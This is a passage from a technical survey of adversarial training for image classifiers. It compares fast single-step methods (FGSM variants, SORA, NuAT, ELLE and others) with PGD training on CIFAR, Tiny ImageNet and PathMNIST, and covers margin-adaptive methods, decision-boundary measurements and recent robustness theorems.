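Keeping the best checkpoint works like early stopping, so a collapse doesn't show up as a score of zero. Plain FGSM got 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy of 69.2% is close to the 71% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping just before the collapse. A large spread between seeds is a better sign of collapse.

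### The ranking

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for some of the methods. The last column gives training time on CIFAR-10 as a share of the time for PGD training with averaged weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 100% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 42% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 37% |
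| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 38% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 26% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 80% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 28% |
| N-AAER | 47.4% | 22.7% | not run | 27% |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 99% |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 27% |
| Checkpoints along the FGSM step | 38.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% | 30% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 28% |
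| ELLE | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 42% |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Whether they surpass it depends on whether PGD training also uses weight averaging, as the single-step methods did. Averaging added 6.2 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10. LIET was the only single-step method to beat PGD training with averaging on any dataset, by 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet.

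LIET and FGSM-PGI did well on all three datasets. Mehouachi and Jabari point out that the strongest single-step methods start the attack somewhere other than the clean image and penalise differences between the logits at the starting point and at the attacked image. FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations made earlier in training, which may be why it needs 18.6 GB of memory on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD. LIET removes information about the label during training and needs no extra memory. Pan and Yao also helped to invent LIET, so its high rank deserves an independent check.

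The ranking also depends on the attack. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET beat PGD training with averaged weights by 56.0% to 54.2%, but under AutoAttack it was half a point behind. Testing with PGD seems to slightly overstate the robustness of single-step training.

ELLE was the least stable method on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would fit two runs at 47% and one at 3%. The same reasoning puts the failed run at about 37% under 50-step PGD, so its gradients were probably masked. Choosing checkpoints by their PGD accuracy doesn't guard against gradient masking and may favour networks that have it. Random-start FGSM also varied a lot on CIFAR-10 (by 5.3 points), as did plain FGSM on Tiny ImageNet (by 3.8 points).

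NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets, probably because one of its settings doesn't suit datasets with many classes.

### How the main repairs work

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared many of the same methods with one of their own. They used six datasets and, with few exceptions, kept each method's settings fixed.

**N-FGSM** adds stronger noise than random-start FGSM and doesn't clip the result:

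η = uniform random noise between −2ε and 2ε in each pixel

δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

A pixel can therefore change by up to 3ε, well outside the perturbation set used at test time. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the root-mean-square change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1) · ε ≈ 1.53ε, compared with about 0.89ε for random-start FGSM. N-FGSM needs no extra computation, but it lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured 79.1% for N-FGSM and 82.6% for random-start FGSM.

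**ATAS**, the method proposed in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, gives each image its own step size. It keeps a running average v of the squared length of the image's loss gradient and sets

α = 2cε / (c + √v), with c = 0.01

ATAS's step is close to 2ε when an image's gradient is tiny, ε when the gradient's length is 0.01, and shorter when the gradient is larger. The shorter steps guard against collapse on the images most likely to set it off, but they also give those images the mildest training examples. On CIFAR-10, ATAS had 87.3% clean accuracy but only 37.3% under AutoAttack. It also stores data for every training image, and Teymourian and colleagues couldn't fit it on their graphics card for Tiny ImageNet.

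**AAER** penalises abnormal adversarial examples, which are images whose loss is lower after the attack step than before it. These become common when training collapses. For a batch of m images with n abnormal ones, the penalty is

(n/m) · ( 1.5 · F + 0.15 · max(D_abnormal − D_normal, 0) )

where F is the average fall in loss over the abnormal examples and each D is the average squared distance that the attack step moves the logits. When a batch has no abnormal examples, the penalty is zero. N-AAER adds this penalty to N-FGSM, which rarely collapses on CIFAR-10 anyway, and the addition made almost no difference there. On CIFAR-100, N-AAER did two points worse than N-FGSM in the benchmark.

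**ELLE** trains the loss to be locally linear. It picks two random points a and b near the image and a third point c on the line between them, a share t of the way from a to b. The penalty is

( L(c) − (1 − t) · L(a) − t · L(b) )²

The penalty is zero if the loss is linear along the line. Computing it takes three extra forward passes but, unlike GradAlign, doesn't require differentiating through a gradient. However, on wide networks, Teymourian and colleagues saw penalties around 10²⁰, which ended training with numerical errors.

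**NuAT** takes the difference between the logits of each clean image and its attacked version, arranges these differences in a matrix with one row per image and one column per class, and adds λ times the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to the loss. For a given total size, the norm is larger when the differences point in many directions, so it discourages varied changes more than uniform ones.

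NuAT's usual setting is λ = 4, which suits about ten classes. Teymourian and colleagues found that training collapsed with more classes, so they used λ = 1. NuAT then scored 22.2% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 14.4% in the benchmark for the same type of network. On CIFAR-10, NuAT led the single-step methods in the benchmark, but their runs with that network averaged only 18.6%, with a spread of 19 points. A method's rank in one training set-up may therefore be a poor guide to how well it does in another.

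### A step between the gradient and its sign

Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that FGSM training collapses under L∞, while the equivalent training under L2 stays stable but gives less robustness to L∞ attacks. They looked for something in between. The Lᵖ norm is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ, which is the L2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the L∞ norm as p grows. With g as the loss gradient and q = p/(p − 1), their attack step is

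δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1), applied to each coordinate

At p = 2, this is the gradient scaled to length ε. As p goes to infinity, q goes to 1 and the exponent goes to zero, so every coordinate moves by the full ε, as in FGSM.

For a gradient of (1, 0.01), FGSM moves both coordinates equally, although the second hardly affects the loss. The new step moves the first coordinate by about ε whatever p is, and the second by 0.86ε at p = 32, 0.22ε at p = 4 and 0.01ε at p = 2.

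No fixed p worked well everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training remained stable up to a p of about 16 to 32, while on CIFAR-100 it collapsed at 16. Values of 2 and 4 were safe but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD. The method therefore chooses p separately for each image, using the participation ratio:

PR = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

This is roughly the number of coordinates that matter in the gradient. It is d if all d coordinates are equally large and 1 if only one of them is non-zero. It also gives the angle between the gradient and its signs, since cos θ = √(PR/d). The participation ratio dropped sharply when training collapsed, so Mehouachi and Jabari blame the collapse on gradients that concentrate in a few pixels while FGSM moves all of them. Their rule reduces the angle by a chosen share β:

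q = 1 + ( cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1 ) / ΔH

ΔH measures how uneven the gradient's coordinates are. It is the average of −log ρᵢ minus the entropy −Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is coordinate i's share of ‖g‖₁. At β = 0, the rule gives plain FGSM. For the gradient (1, 0.01) and β = 0.04, the rule gives p ≈ 76 and moves the second coordinate by 0.94ε, so the correction to FGSM can be quite small.

In the FastAT Benchmark, this change to FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.3% to 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and added only 2% to training time. With a noisy start and a penalty on logit differences, the method reached 49.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on CIFAR-100, close to LIET on both.

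As a control, Mehouachi and Jabari combined the same two additions with the ordinary FGSM step. One of three seeds collapsed at epoch 37, but the other two averaged 49.3% under AutoAttack, only 0.3 points below the Lᵖ version. So the robustness gain comes mostly from the additions. The Lᵖ step mainly makes training more stable, and it also gave about three points more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, the Lᵖ step alone collapsed late in training, after the checkpoint used in the benchmark.

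Some of the benefit may come from shorter perturbations, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued for random starts. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 pixel values, a perturbation at p = 32 has at most 78% of the Euclidean length of an FGSM perturbation.

The method's lead at large radii also depends on the attack. On a wide network at ε = 16/255, its lead over N-FGSM was 12 points under 50-step PGD but only 3.4 points under AutoAttack (25.9% against 22.5%).

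### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained on plain FGSM at 8/255, against FGSM at other perturbation sizes. It classified 38.2% of images correctly at 3/255 but 91.3% at 5/255. This is the boundary distortion found by Kim and colleagues, who adjusted the step length by checking several points along the step. SORA instead estimates the best length from gradients that training already computes.

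The estimate comes from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic along the step, it peaks at

α* = α / ( 1 − p·g′ / ‖g‖₁ )

The fraction p·g′/‖g‖₁ is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by its slope at the start. On the made-up curve s(k) = 1 − 8k(1 − k), the score falls at a rate of 8 at the image and rises at the same rate after the full step. The fraction is −1, so the formula gives half the full step, where the score is lowest. If the fraction is 1 or more, the loss is still rising at least as fast as at the start, and SORA uses the largest step it allows.

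In practice, the method runs as follows:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image and compute the gradient.
2. Move each pixel value in the direction of its gradient sign by a random amount between 0 and α*, without clipping to the perturbation set.
3. Train on the result. The backward pass that updates the weights also gives g′ if the program extends it to the input.
4. Update a running average v of the fraction p·g′/‖g‖₁, giving the new batch a weight of 5%.
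5. For a later batch, set α* = 0.02/(1 − v), with a maximum of 2ε.

At ε = 8/255, the step gets shorter only when v is below about 0.68. All images in a batch share the same α*, unlike in ATAS.

The early-warning measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between the same two gradients. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to drop around batch 3775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3825. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment measure provided a warning at about the same time but needs extra computation. Fifty batches is only about an eighth of an epoch, but a program could switch to a stronger attack in that time.

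The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the same type of network throughout. PathMNIST contains small images of colorectal cancer tissue, sorted into nine classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| ATAS | 37.3% | 17.2% | 0.9% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| N-AAER | 44.0% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
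| ELLE | 40.6% | 19.7% | 34.6% |
| NuAT | 45.9% | 22.1% | 10.4% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.3% | 20.7% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.2% | 22.9% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR, SORA is no more robust than N-FGSM. It used the largest allowed step almost throughout, so its adaptive part had little effect. On PathMNIST, most of the single-step methods failed, but SORA did not. However, Teymourian and colleagues tuned SORA on PathMNIST, while the other methods mostly kept settings recommended for CIFAR. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, compared with 45.6% for SORA, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly nine points. SORA is also sensitive to its settings, and its PathMNIST score fell to 19.9% when the formula for α* used 0.05 instead of 0.02.

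On Tiny ImageNet with a wide network, SORA scored 14.3% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 16.6%, so their claim that SORA matches or beats the best single-step methods in every setting isn't quite right.

The ablation by Teymourian and colleagues suggests that SORA's success comes mainly from the step length, although they credit much of it to variety in the perturbations. Accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without the estimated step size, but by only 0.2 points without the random amounts per pixel.

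### Sparse attacks, where the step length is not the problem

A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but it can change each by any amount. The number of changed pixels is often called the L0 norm. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) studied single-step training against attacks that change up to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Training with a 20-step sparse attack gave 36.2% accuracy under an ensemble of strong sparse attacks, while training with a one-step attack gave 0.0%.

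The benchmark tested whether the step was merely too long by scaling down the one-step perturbations and retesting the collapsed network. Its accuracy was 77.5% on clean images, 69.1% at a fifth of the full perturbation, and 90.4% at full size. No tested length brought accuracy close to the zero that the ensemble reached, and the ensemble's perturbations were also far from the one-step ones. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, which per-image step sizes can't correct. Gradient alignment was also ineffective or insufficient. N-FGSM's noise changes more pixels, but alone it raised accuracy only to 0.3%.

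Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the shape of the perturbation set. Under L∞, a small change in the weights usually moves the worst perturbation only a little. Under a pixel limit, it can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, which abruptly changes the gradient used to update the weights. They measured much sharper curvature in the training loss under a pixel limit than under L1, L2 or L∞, even when the attack could change only one pixel.

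The paper's remedy smooths the training loss by combining the TRADES loss, soft labels built from the network's earlier predictions, and N-FGSM's noise. Accuracy under the ensemble rose to 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. The 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5% but took more than five hours. The soft labels seem to matter most, since they raised the accuracy of basic one-step training from 0.0% to 29.3%, while adding the clean loss raised it only to 2.6%.

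### How much of the gap remains

On the benchmark's own datasets, the best single-step method now nearly matches PGD training with averaged weights. It is 0.4 points behind on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gap is about 40 of the 10,000 test images. PGD training itself leaves about half of the test images open to attack, so the gap hardly matters for most purposes.

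Reliability is the larger problem. PathMNIST images are about as small as CIFAR images, yet on PathMNIST SORA was 15 points behind ten-step PGD and 5 points behind two-step PGD. Two-step PGD takes three forward and backward passes per batch, compared with two for SORA, but it looks like the safer fast method for a new kind of data, at least at this radius.

The time saved also disappears quickly if a method needs tuning. In the benchmark, LIET took 43 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 and PGD with averaged weights took 117, so three LIET runs take longer than one PGD run.

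## Boundaries that multi-step training pushes too far

Multi-step training rarely causes boundary distortion, but it can still put the boundary in the wrong place. It uses the same perturbation radius for every image, however close the image is to another class, and it often lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten percentage points.

### When the radius reaches past the true boundary

Suppose ε = 1 and each input is a single number, with negative numbers in class A and positive numbers in class B. The true boundary is at 0. The training set has three A inputs at −0.2 and two B inputs, at 0.5 and 2.

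An attack can move the A inputs as far as 0.8, and training then labels 0.8 as A, although it belongs to B. The classifier can't be robust on both the A inputs and the B input at 0.5, because it would have to answer A everywhere from −1.2 to 0.8 and B everywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, and those ranges overlap between −0.5 and 0.8.

| Boundary | Correct on clean inputs | Robust at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
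| At 0 (the true boundary) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| At 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Adversarial training selects the boundary at 0.9, which misclassifies every new B input between 0 and 0.9. Leaving the B input at 0.5 out of the training set would only hide this problem, because any boundary between 0.8 and 1 would then classify every training input correctly, with or without an attack, and still be in the wrong place.

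In *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) split the PGD objective into two parts, one for altered inputs that still belong to their original class and one for those that don't. The second part teaches the network wrong labels, which they compare to training on noisy labels. This part grows with the training radius. Consistent with this, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* that as they increased the radius, clean accuracy kept falling while the gains in robustness shrank.

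The explanation is less convincing for photographs at 8/255, where people rarely see the class change. Nobody can count how many training examples cross the true boundary, because no available classifier is always right. However, an altered image may end up among another class's images in the network's internal representation, which makes it hard to fit even if it looks unchanged to a person.

### TRADES and the boundary error

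Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the example above, the boundary at 0 has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 4/5, while the boundary at 0.9 has a natural error of 1/5 and a boundary error of 0.

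In the paper's own, more extreme example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures.

TRADES minimises smooth substitutes for the two errors. With several classes, the loss for an image x is

−log p_y(x) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

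Here p(x) is the vector of class probabilities, x′ ranges over the perturbation set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two vectors are equal. A larger β puts more weight on the boundary error. In 2019, TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy, compared with at most 47% for the defences that Athalye and colleagues had examined.

TRADES lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up, but it doesn't change the radius ε. It penalises any change in output within ε of any image, so it can push the boundary as far as PGD training does. TRADES also pushes the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy together even when the network misclassifies the clean image, a weakness described in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024). MART, a method from 2020, adds an extra penalty for misclassified images.

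### Stopping soon after the label flips

Friendly adversarial training uses milder examples. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, replace the inner maximum with a minimum. Among the allowed changes that the network clearly misclassifies, they choose the one with the lowest loss:

minimise L(θ, x′, y) over x′, subject to L(θ, x′, y) − min over classes c of L(θ, x′, c) ≥ ρ

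The constant ρ sets how clear the mistake has to be. In practice, the program runs PGD and stops τ steps after the predicted label first flips. If the label never flips, PGD runs all its steps. Stopping early also saves gradient computations.

In the one-dimensional example, with the current boundary at 0, a step size of 0.3 and τ = 0, the attack moves the A inputs from −0.2 to 0.1 and stops. It moves the B input from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to −0.1. The training examples at 0.1 and −0.1 pull the boundary in opposite directions but keep it near 0, whereas full PGD would supply examples at 0.8 and −0.5.

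This depends on a nearby B input pulling the boundary back. The attack stops at the network's own boundary and doesn't use any information about the true one. Without the B input at 0.5, the A inputs would push the boundary a little further each time until it passed 0.8, as in standard training.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small network and two CIFAR-10 classes. In the seventh layer, the two classes were well separated for clean images, heavily mixed after 20 PGD steps, and much less mixed when PGD stopped at the first wrong label. They concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. When Huang and colleagues retested training with early stopping, its accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of standard PGD training on clean images but 1.4 points lower under 100-step PGD.

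### Adapting the margin to the image

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, reported that adversarial training widens the margin along some attack directions more than robustness requires. Their method trains on extra examples with deliberately wrong labels, using a term added to the TRADES loss. In the one-dimensional example, an altered A input at 1.2, labeled B, would keep the boundary from moving beyond 1.2.

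Moderate-margin training, the method of Liang and colleagues, gives each image its own radius. They first train a standard network at 8/255 and estimate the margins with DeepFool. Correctly classified images get a radius of 5/255 if they are among the 40% closest to the boundary, 10/255 if they are in the next 30%, and 15/255 if they are in the last 30%. The method doesn't attack misclassified images. To save time, the experiments used the network's largest logit as a substitute for the margin. The loss is

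−log p_y(x′) − log( 1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) ) + ¼ · ‖z_t(x) − z(x)‖₂²

The second term penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. The third keeps the clean image's logits, z(x), close to the logits z_t(x) of a teacher network trained at the smaller radius of 6/255.

With the planned shares, the average radius for correctly classified images is 9.5/255, so the method is milder only for images near the boundary. Accordingly, the trained network had fewer small margins and more large ones than a network given standard training.

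Calibrated training, from Huang and colleagues, multiplies the perturbation at each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, which a second network outputs. This second network is trained to keep the perturbation close to the original attack while leaving the image recognisable as its own class. No classifier is always correct, so the method uses the network under training to check whether the image is still recognisable.

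The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using 18-layer networks. PGD takes 20 steps. The logit attack runs PGD on differences between logits instead of on the cross-entropy loss.

| Comparison | Training | Clean | PGD | Logit attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | PGD | 83.0% | 52.9% | 50.9% | not run |
| | TRADES | 82.8% | 52.8% | 50.9% | not run |
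| | MART | 83.0% | 53.9% | 49.9% | not run |
| | Friendly | 85.1% | 52.1% | 50.4% | not run |
| | Calibrated, robust setting | 84.1% | 55.6% | 50.8% | not run |
| | Calibrated, accurate setting | 88.0% | 51.1% | 47.8% | not run |
| Liang and colleagues | PGD | 83.5% | 52.7% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| | TRADES | 81.6% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| | MART | 81.4% | 55.3% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| | Helper-based | 86.0% | 52.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
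| | Moderate-margin | 85.3% | 55.6% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

In the second comparison, clean accuracy varies by almost five points but AutoAttack accuracy by only about one. Helper-based training lowered the natural error from 16.5% to 14.1% and raised the boundary error from 35.8% to 38.7%. An attack could still flip most of the additional clean images it classified correctly. This supports the idea that standard training pushes some of the boundary further than it needs to, since moving it back reduced robustness very little.

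The differences under AutoAttack are small, and all the scores are a little too high because Liang and colleagues chose each network's best checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set. They also claim that moderate-margin training is the most robust method on the house-number images of SVHN. This is true under PGD, but under AutoAttack it scored 52.1% and TRADES scored 53.4%.

Max-margin training sets each image's radius to its current margin, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its predicted label. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) trains each image on that perturbation and connects minimising the loss there to enlarging the margin directly.

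Adaptive radii don't protect a method from gradient masking. Customised adversarial training adapts both the radius and the label to each image. On CIFAR-10, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) report in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* that it scored 73.4% under PGD but 34.8% under AutoAttack.

### Separate classes for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich gave up the requirement that a clean image and its attacked copy belong to the same class. For C original classes, their network has 2C outputs, one for clean and one for attacked images of each class. Training minimises

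L_CE(x, y) + λ · L_CE(x′, y + C)

where y + C is the attacked version of class y. The attack aims at a random class other than these two. At test time, the network takes the larger probability in each pair and predicts the original class with the highest result.

One argument is that two simple boundaries can be easier to learn than one complicated boundary. For k classifiers of complexity V and n training images, a standard bound on the gap between training and test error grows with √((V + log k)/n). If splitting the classes halves V and doubles k, this becomes √((V/2 + log 2k)/n), which is smaller when V is large. Admittedly, the argument concerns ordinary error and assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the network.

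The following results use a larger network on CIFAR-10, again at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 85.1% | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| Helper-based | 84.9% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| Separate classes, λ = 1 | 95.0% | 54.6% | 40.1% |
| Separate classes, λ = 8 | 92.6% | not run | 45.9% |

The network with separate classes keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy, but its accuracy is 14.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 3-point gap for standard PGD training. Levi and Kontorovich suggest that this is because the extra classes consist of PGD examples. Extra classes can't separate identical inputs, such as a clean B and an attacked A that both sit at 0.6 in the one-dimensional example. In a photograph, however, an attack leaves a pattern across thousands of pixels. The method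 relies on recognising this pattern, as networks learn to do by accident in label leaking, and another attack may leave a different one.

The result also depends on what the attacker knows. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3% when the attack did not account for how the network combines the paired outputs, and 40.1% when it used the exact rule. The lower figure is the right one to compare with other defences.

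The network with separate classes (λ = 1) makes fewer mistakes than the PGD-trained one if less than about 46% of inputs come from AutoAttack and the rest are clean. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, which would be wrong for a security system.

### Three measurements of the distance

Studies of the finished boundary seem to disagree about how far adversarial training moves it. Mickisch and colleagues trained networks on L∞ attacks and found larger margins under L2 as well. On handwritten digits, the average L2 margin was nearly twice that of ordinary training. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, measured average distances on CIFAR-10 and got opposite results for two networks:

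| Network and norm | Ordinary training | L∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, L2 | 0.179 | 0.102 |
| 18 layers, L∞ | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 50 layers, L2 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 50 layers, L∞ | 0.02 | 0.303 |

Measured with DeepFool, images were closer to the 18-layer network's decision boundary after adversarial training, yet the network classified 57% of images correctly under L∞ PGD. Garaev and colleagues therefore questioned whether DeepFool measures distance reliably.

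The 57% accuracy under PGD looks more doubtful than the average DeepFool distance of 0.014, because DeepFool can overstate a margin but not understate it. If 57% of images had margins above 8/255 (about 0.031), those images alone would bring the average to at least 0.018. So if the test used that radius, PGD must have missed some adversarial examples. The network's clean accuracy of 94% is also about ten points higher than PGD training at 8/255 usually gives, so its training was probably too weak.

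For the 50-layer network, by contrast, the average L∞ distance of 0.303 is almost certainly too high, because five PGD steps with a radius of 0.25 cut the network's accuracy to 5.2%. Garaev and colleagues seem to have measured the same L2 perturbation in both norms, while Mickisch and colleagues used a separate L∞ version of DeepFool. Measuring an L2 perturbation in L∞ can overstate the L∞ distance, as in the toy classifier with weights (3, 4), where the shortest L2 change has an L∞ size of 0.16 but the L∞ margin is only 0.143. The increase in L2 distance is more believable and agrees with the earlier study. The two studies therefore conflict on only one network, and some transfer between norms remains likely.

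Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, also found that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the L2 distance rose from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of about 17. But the boundary also became flatter, and DeepFool reached it in a median of two steps instead of four.

A flat boundary helps attackers who see only the predicted label. They find a point on the boundary, estimate which way the boundary faces by submitting nearby images, and use that direction to find a smaller perturbation. One attack of this kind, GeoDA, assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. It did about as well as another attack, HSJA, on the ordinary network, but needed much smaller perturbations than HSJA on the adversarially trained one.

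Rahmati and colleagues also report that adversarial training increased the necessary perturbation by a factor of less than 17 for label-only attacks, with smaller increases when the attacks had few queries. This is weaker evidence for the effect of flatness, because an attack with few queries ends far from the nearest boundary point on either network, which brings the ratio between the two perturbations closer to one. If the attack overshot by 5 units on both networks, the ratio would be 8.6/5.2, or about 1.7, whatever the boundary's shape. For the same number of queries, every label-only attack still needed a larger perturbation on the adversarially trained network, so the defence helps against these attacks too.

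These studies don't show whether the boundary is in the right place, because a large average distance to it can include margins that are too large. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, TRADES produced the fewest small margins and the most large ones, but had one of the lowest clean accuracies. The average can also be large while some images remain close to the boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) consider it unclear whether robust training increases the margin of each vulnerable image, so in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* they track how fast the boundary moves relative to individual images.

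### How far a robust boundary has to move

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on the displacement. They compare the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack to the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point. Geometric accuracy is the Hausdorff distance between the two within a bounded region. It is the farthest that any point one classifier assigns to a given class lies from the other classifier's region for that class. The limits are

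distance ≤ C₀ · √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners

distance ≤ C₁ · ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

The constants depend on the data and the norm but not on ε. The main result assumes that:

- there are two classes, and the classifier can take any shape;
- training finds the exact minimum of the error under attack, with unlimited data;
- inputs can occur everywhere, and the class densities have no sudden jumps;
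- near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.

A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the robust classifier cuts off the tip of a corner to a depth t. The tip's area grows as t², and the difference between the densities there grows as t, so the extra error on clean inputs grows as t³. The cut also shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to t, which removes about εt of the error under attack. Cutting deeper lowers the net error under attack until t³ is comparable to εt, so t is about √ε.

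The example with alternating labels doesn't contradict the theorem, because its densities are discontinuous and its stripes narrow as ε shrinks, whereas the theorem applies to fixed data.

An earlier bound for the same distance was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR image (d = 3,072) at ε = 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so the bound is almost uninformative. The exponents of ε in the new theorem don't depend on d, but the constants do. In the smooth case, C₁ is proportional to d, and dε is about 96, although no two images are more than 1 apart under L∞. With finite data, the theorem needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which here is more than 10^6,900. The theorem therefore shows that robustness doesn't inherently require a badly misplaced boundary, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the lost accuracy on photographs is avoidable.

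In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026), Zhang, Peng and Yang proved that attacks cause some unavoidable extra error in the worst case, even with complete knowledge of the data. Where the more probable class changes within a small region, a classifier can follow the change and leave nearby inputs open to attack, or ignore it and misclassify part of the region. Under their smoothness assumptions, the extra error is proportional to the attack radius ε when few inputs are nearly tied between the classes. With more near-ties or rougher class probabilities, it can scale with a smaller power of ε, such as ε^0.75. At a radius of 0.01, the extra error would then be of order 0.03 instead of 0.01. At some radii, a classifier that learns at the best possible rate on clean data cannot also learn at the best possible rate under attack.

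## Networks trained in one norm and attacked in another

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only the gradient of the loss. Their conjecture covers only other algorithms under the same norm and radius.

### Other attacks in the same ball

The main support for the conjecture was that many restarts of PGD ended at loss peaks of nearly equal height. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the L∞ ball, and the perturbations leading to them were almost perpendicular to each other. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain a great many adversarial examples of similar strength, so it hardly matters which one a search finds.

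Other attacks mostly gave similar results. The team's CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with a different loss. On digits at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts, so one short run is not the strongest attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested the same digit network against a wider range of L∞ attacks, some of which only estimated the gradient or borrowed it from another network. Together, these attacks left 88% accuracy, two points less than basic PGD did alone.

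The gap was larger with AutoAttack. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons by Levi, Liang, Bashivan and their colleagues, networks trained on PGD lost four to five points of accuracy when tested on AutoAttack instead of PGD. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so much of this loss probably comes from AutoAttack using gradients better than PGD does.

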